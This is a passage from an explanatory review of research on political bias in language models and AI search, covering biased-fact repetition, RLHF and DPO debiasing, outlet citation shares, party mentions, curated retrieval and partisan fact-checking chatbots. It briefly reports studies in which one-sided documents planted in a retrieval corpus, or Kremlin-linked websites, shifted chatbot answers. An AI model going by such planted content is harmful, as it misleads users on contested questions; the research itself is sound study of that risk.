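The table gives results for the four models Lai and colleagues ranked. They excluded GPT-4o mini from the ranking because it had written the reference answers. The last column shows the gap between right-leaning and centrist biased facts, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Model | Coverage | Left | Centre | Right | Right minus centre, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
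| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% | 3.1 (−1.3 to 7.5) |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% | 0.9 (−3.5 to 5.3) |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 2.7 (−1.6 to 7.2) |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 1.8 (−2.7 to 6.1) |

All four models repeated right-leaning biased facts more often than centrist ones, which Lai and colleagues call selective amplification. But they acknowledge that the interval around each gap includes zero. The four results are also not independent, because all the models answered the same questions and were scored with the same labels. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 questions, the gap changed sign between runs for Qwen2 and DeepSeek. This happened partly because an average article supplied only 0.9 biased facts, so a model often repeated either all of a side's biased facts or none.

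The models repeated about half to three-fifths of the biased facts, and their Coverage of neutral facts was similar. They appear to treat biased facts much like any others and fail to filter them out. "Amplification" also suggests that biased facts are more likely than others to reach the answer, which these results don't show.

Lai and colleagues then tested six newer or larger models on 500 of the questions. They compared Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with versions about ten times their size (72B and 70B). Both larger versions repeated more of the biased facts from every side, by 3.1 to 12.5 points, while Coverage hardly changed. Each score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so some of these increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that larger models filter out more bias. Newer models didn't have a lower BiasRatio than older ones of similar size either.

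The extra models don't support the claim about right-leaning facts. Four of the six repeated centrist biased facts most often. All six repeated left-leaning ones least often, between 3 and 13 points less than right-leaning ones, which is a more consistent pattern than the one the paper emphasises. However, the prompt always presented the left-leaning article first and the right-leaning one last, so the models may have used more of whichever article came last. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found no significant effect of article order when models from the same families summarised news, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for question answering. Repeating the test with the articles shuffled would show whether order explains the result.

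### Attempts to remove biased facts

Lai and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the bias. Two changed only the prompt. One prompt explained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting and asked for balance, and the other just asked the model to be neutral. The other two, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), retrained the model on pairs of answers in which one was more biased than the other. DPO makes the less biased answer in each pair more likely without using a separate reward model. The last column of the table averages selective bias over the three sides.

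| Model and method | Coverage | BiasRatio | Biased facts repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 44.7% | 7.9% | 53.6% |
| Explanation of leanings | 43.7% | 7.0% | 55.6% |
| Request for neutrality | 43.7% | 6.7% | 57.6% |
| RLHF | 40.4% | 6.4% | 62.2% |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2 7B, unchanged | 54.0% | 10.0% | 60.1% |
| Explanation of leanings | 44.8% | 7.1% | 57.3% |
| Request for neutrality | 42.8% | 6.7% | 58.2% |
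| DPO | 20.6% | 2.4% | 66.1% |

Every method lowered both the BiasRatio and Coverage. Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly made the models say less. Only the explanation of leanings, used with Qwen2, reduced the share of biased facts repeated from all three sides, and it also lowered Coverage by 9 points. A developer who looked only at the BiasRatio would choose DPO, even though it removed more than half of the neutral information from Qwen2's answers.

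The DPO results are hard to reconcile. If an answer gets shorter but repeats just as many biased facts, its BiasRatio should rise, but the reported ratio fell by about two-thirds for Llama and three-quarters for Qwen2. Long answers full of material that matches none of the reference facts could explain these numbers, as could a scoring error. The paper doesn't report the length of these answers, so the conclusion that DPO shortened them is less certain than the conclusion that they lost information.

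### Why citations and facts can point in different directions

Dai and colleagues found a leftward lean in citations, while Lai and colleagues found, if anything, a slight rightward lean in biased facts. The two studies have three models in common, and they found opposite leans in all three.

| Model | CPI (positive means left) | Left-leaning biased facts repeated | Right-leaning biased facts repeated |
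|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 46.3% | 55.8% |

These results can all be right. An answer about the minimum-wage law could cite the left-leaning article for the $15 figure, which all three articles report, and then name the governor's largest donor, whom only the right-leaning article mentions. The answer would count as a left-leaning citation in one study and a right-leaning biased fact in the other. Lai and colleagues also divide only the biased facts by side, not the neutral ones, so a model could use more of the left-leaning article overall and still repeat more biased facts from the right-leaning one.

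The CPI is also an average, so opposite leans on different topics can cancel out, as they can in questionnaire scores. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) address this with two measures, one for how unevenly each summary covers its sources and another for whether the same group gains across all the summaries. Almost all of the 13 models they tested favoured some group overall.

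Huang and colleagues had 13 open models summarise left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles together, then used a classifier to label the political leaning of the result. The summaries over-represented partisan content and under-represented centrist content. Kennedy and colleagues, by contrast, found that summaries of single articles tended towards the centre. The two studies used different tasks and different raters, and Dai and colleagues' results suggest that judging a text's leaning without its source is difficult. A classifier trained for the purpose may do better than a chatbot, but a single sentence contains little evidence of political leaning.

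*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured which side the answer takes, which none of the measures above shows. The researchers added accurate but one-sided documents to a corpus and gave Claude Opus 4.8 the top five search results. A judge model then scored its answers to 210 contested questions as 1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against). At the highest concentration of added documents tested, the answers averaged 0.37 when those documents were in favour and −0.33 when they were against. When the system instead selected two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, the averages were 0.15 and 0.04. Keeping the original search results and only telling the model to weigh both sides narrowed the gap much less, with averages of 0.26 and −0.29.

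Balanced documents brought the much newer model's average stance close to neutral, but "for" and "against" don't correspond to left and right. A model with a consistent left-wing lean might support a carbon tax and oppose the death penalty, and the two answers would cancel out in the average. To detect that lean, researchers would have to also score the same answers as left or right.

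## What do chatbots with live web search cite on political questions?

In most retrieval experiments so far, researchers chose the documents, so they could compare what a model received with what it wrote. They usually can't do this with commercial chatbots that search the web, because they see only the answer and its links, not the search queries the system ran or the other pages it found. If most of the links go to left-leaning newspapers, the cause could be the queries, the ranking of the results, the model's choice among the pages, or the mix of articles on the web.

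### Which news outlets the chatbots cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied answers from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and pick the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 links, 9% of them to news outlets.

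Yang scored the outlets by their audiences, using a dataset that matches more than 1.5 million Twitter users to American voter registration records. An outlet's score is close to −1 if mostly Democrats share its articles and close to 1 if mostly Republicans do. Outlets below −0.33 count as left-leaning, those above 0.33 as right-leaning, and the rest as centre. The last column of the table uses separate quality ratings.

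| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

The paper's text gives the centre shares as 75.2% for Google and 72.8% for Perplexity, but its table has the two figures the other way round. With the table's figures, the three shares for each system add up to about 100%, whereas with the text's they add up to 102.3% for Google and 97.6% for Perplexity.

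These shares depend on how the outlets are labelled. CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* all count as centre here, but CNN counted as left in Dai and colleagues' citation experiment, so the table may understate the lean. On the other hand, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC count as left-leaning because of the Americans who share them on Twitter, which is weak evidence of their politics at home.

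Yang describes the result as a pronounced liberal bias. Right-leaning outlets are rare in the answers, but their share doesn't show bias unless it is compared with their share of the articles available to cite. Suppose a search on the minimum wage finds 30 relevant and reliable articles, ten from left-leaning outlets, 19 from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A system that picked from these at random would, on average, cite left-leaning outlets ten times as often as right-leaning ones. Some outlets may also block the company's software or have published nothing on the question. And a preference for reliable outlets could look like a political preference, as in the controlled experiments.

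Dai and colleagues gave models one article from each side, and the models scored from about 5 to 11 on the Citation Preference Index. The shares in the table would give scores between 90 and 96. The models and outlet ratings differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the imbalance arises before the model chooses among the pages it has received.

Yang tried to rule out the possibility that users' questions produced the lean. A regression that controlled for each question's topic and purpose still gave baseline shares of 18.5% for left-leaning outlets and 2.5% for right-leaning ones. But controlling for topic doesn't account for which articles were available to answer each question. Most of the questions also weren't political, and the most frequently cited outlets include TechRadar and the sports channel ESPN.

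Users didn't seem to mind the lean, or perhaps didn't notice it. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, users tended to prefer the longer answer, and their preference wasn't significantly related to the politics or quality of the outlets cited.

### Comparisons with ordinary search

An ordinary search engine shows what a user would otherwise have found, though it is an imperfect baseline because it may have a slant of its own. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search systems and through ordinary Google and Bing. They rated the cited websites with Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores outlets from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The websites cited by each of the eight systems averaged left of zero, so the lean isn't unique to AI.

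Among the AI systems, Zhang and colleagues single out Gemini, where 6.4% of the rated citations went to sites rated below −5, and Grok, which they call the least neutral. Only 16% of Grok's answers had sources averaging exactly zero. This is a weak measure of neutrality because an answer averaging −0.2 fails it just as one averaging −8 does. Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers.

Two other studies found that some AI systems cite more right-leaning outlets than ordinary search does. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics, such as the Gaza war, every day for a week and compared the links with those from Google News. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o mini gave more weight to right-leaning outlets, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them slightly more weight. Gemini 2.0 Flash tilted modestly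 to the left. Each model drew on 117 to 157 websites, compared with 291 for Google News.

The other study, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. For the same queries, the Overviews linked to significantly fewer left-leaning sources than the ordinary results did, and to more centrist and right-leaning ones. They also linked to more sources with low credibility ratings. However, most of the queries were about everyday subjects, and only about a fifth of the linked websites had a political rating.

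These findings are consistent with the left-leaning shares in the table, because a system can cite left-leaning sources much more often than right-leaning ones and still cite them less often than ordinary search does. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the system is compared with, as well as on the model.

The sources chatbots cite can also depend on the language of the question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about that day's BBC News stories. The best chatbots got more than 90% right, but they drew on noticeably different sources. In Hindi, accuracy fell to 79%, and the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A Hindi speaker may therefore get an account of Indian events based on foreign or English-language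 sources. Suzgun and colleagues didn't measure whether those sources had a different political slant.

Over 70% of the errors in that study came from finding the wrong page or no relevant page. A model that had the right page nearly always gave the right answer. Questions with a subtly false premise were much harder, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. People often build disputed claims into political questions, so a chatbot with live search may not correct the false ones.

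### Party mentions before two elections

You can't tell from an outlet's politics which parties its articles discuss. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) counted mentions of parties and politicians in the week before each of two 2024 elections, the European Parliament election in June and the US presidential election. They programmed bots to search Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland, Portugal and 15 American counties, using queries that named no party or candidate, such as "european elections choose party". They also put similar questions to the chatbots Microsoft Copilot, which had live web access, and ChatGPT, which didn't.

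They sorted the mentions in Europe into five groups, from radical left to radical right, and compared each group's share of mentions with its result in the previous election, its standing in the polls and its share of news coverage. The comparison with news coverage is useful because in every country except Poland, radical-right parties got more coverage than their electoral strength would suggest.

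On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 32 percentage points above its previous election result, 30 above its polling and 17 above its share of news coverage. The other search engines showed the same pattern. ChatGPT also overrepresented the radical right relative to its votes and polling, but not relative to its news coverage. Both chatbots overrepresented Green parties relative to most of the benchmarks.

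In the United States, the two parties got similar numbers of mentions, so Damião and colleagues also looked at issues. When Google's results named an issue, it mattered more to Republican voters than to Democratic ones 83% of the time. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the share was 62%. The other search engines were more balanced, and Copilot closely resembled Bing.

The evidence about chatbots with live search is thin. Damião and colleagues collected 4,358 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers, some of them from ChatGPT without web access. They report that the radical right was the most-mentioned group in all four search engines and in ChatGPT, but not in Copilot, the only chatbot that searched the web. A chatbot that relies on a search engine could reproduce a skew in the engine's results, but this study doesn't show that happening.

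The researchers also didn't record whether mentions were favourable. If a chatbot linked to a critical article in *Le Monde* about Marine Le Pen's party, Yang would count a left-leaning citation, while Damião and colleagues would count a mention of the radical right. The two studies can therefore get opposite results and both be right. Damião and colleagues argue that visibility affects how people vote whatever the tone. If so, an excess of mentions would matter even if most were hostile, but it wouldn't show that the answers favoured the party.

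### A curated collection or the open web

An organisation can avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting its chatbot to documents it has checked. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested this approach in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) for Evrópuvefur, an independent, state-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks.

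Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice. The first time, they used about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. The second time, they searched the web, with instructions to prefer reputable sources and avoid blogs and partisan sites. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers.

With web search, the answers addressed the question in 91.5% of the reviews, compared with 48.5% for the curated collection. When the collection lacked the information, the answer usually included a statement that it was missing. But reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, mostly because they considered it untrustworthy. They did so in 6% of the answers from the collection, but the rates aren't directly comparable because reviewers could object to the service's own articles only for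 being out of date.

Einarsson and colleagues also used a national survey of media audiences to score the politics of the Icelandic news outlets cited in the web answers. An outlet's score was the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, so one with 40% on the right and 25% on the left would score 0.15. The outlets cited averaged 0.17, compared with about zero for the population as a whole. The public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source and the one the public considers most independent, didn't appear in any of the 287 answers.

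The apparent slant in live search disappeared in a second test. The researchers put the same questions to the same model with the same search tool and nearly the same prompt, but had it return its citations in a fixed format instead of writing them into the answer. This time the model cited RÚV, the broadcaster missing from the first test, 50 times, about 4% of all citations, and the average lean was −0.01. The tests also took place a few days apart, so either the format or the date could explain the change. The model may have read RÚV's pages in both tests and listed them only in the second. In any case, Gemini left RÚV out in only one configuration, so the omission doesn't reflect a stable preference.

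The instruction to prefer reputable sources had little effect. Adding a list of trusted websites to the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%, but the average political lean stayed the same.

The study also doesn't show that the curated collection was politically neutral. The audience survey covers news outlets, so it couldn't be used to score the service's own articles, and the reviewers checked whether sources were sound, not whether an answer gave both sides. A curated collection lets its editors control what the model can cite, which helps if they are fair and careful. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers might have had pro-EU views, and one of the outlets the reviewers often objected to was a broadcaster that openly opposes the EU.

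Ratings of whole outlets can also mislead. The reviewers objected to eight citations of Vísir, a mainstream news site, and the ones they called untrustworthy were all opinion pieces by members of the public. The audits of commercial chatbots would give these pieces the same political score as articles by Vísir's newsroom.

Another weakness of open search, which a closed collection doesn't share, is that anyone can publish pages for it to find. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of websites in a third of the answers tested. Later research attributed this mainly to niche questions with little reliable coverage. Small languages probably have many such gaps in coverage.

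### Fact-checking with partisan sources

Slanted sources matter more if people accept what a chatbot tells them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to reflect its outlets' ideology. Both had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible.

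In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second each participant chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
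| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People followed the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, even when they saw its politics as different from their own. The political distance between participant and chatbot mattered only in the first experiment, and only for true headlines, mainly those that favoured the other side. Given the choice, 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the chatbot on their own side.

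The partisan chatbots still labelled most headlines correctly. The left-leaning one was correct on 88% to 91% of true headlines and the right-leaning one on 80% to 86%. The gap was smaller on false headlines. The fact-checking sites probably helped, so a chatbot limited to partisan outlets might do worse.

This is good evidence that people trust a chatbot's verdict on a factual claim, but weaker evidence about the effect of slanted retrieval. Every chatbot had both partisan sources and a partisan prompt, and no participant used a chatbot with neither, so the researchers can't tell how much the sources contributed. They also measured trust in headlines, not opinions on policy. A one-sided choice of true facts might change those opinions even if all the chatbot's verdicts were correct.

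### Summaries of a page the reader has chosen

Browsers now offer AI summaries of the open page, which removes the search step. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Perplexity's Comet to summarize 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of every article and summary.

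On average, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while only about 5% of neutral articles got a summary that leaned either way. At these rates, about 1,650 articles got a less slanted summary and about 440 neutral ones got a slanted summary. This fits Kennedy and colleagues' results. GPT-5.2's ratings of ideological slant are fairly rough, since they matched human labels 80% of the time in a check on only 25 articles and their summaries.

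The results suggest that a model can tone down a slanted article it is given. They don't show whether live search finds a balanced set of articles, because the researchers opened each page themselves. Someone who reads only right-leaning outlets would get milder summaries of those outlets' articles but still wouldn't see the stories the outlets left out.

The browsers also treated the parties differently. They neutralised 41% of the articles favourable to Republicans but 23% of the unfavourable ones, while for Democrats the figures were 35% and 33%. In Edge, 53% of right-leaning articles became less slanted, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest the difference between the parties may come from how the original articles express praise and criticism.

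More neutral summaries can make the collection as a whole less balanced. Of the original articles, 4,203 were unfavourable to Republicans and 2,136 to Democrats, a ratio of 2.0 to 1. At the average rates, about 3,250 and 1,420 of these would have unfavourable summaries, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. This excludes the few neutral articles whose summaries took a side.
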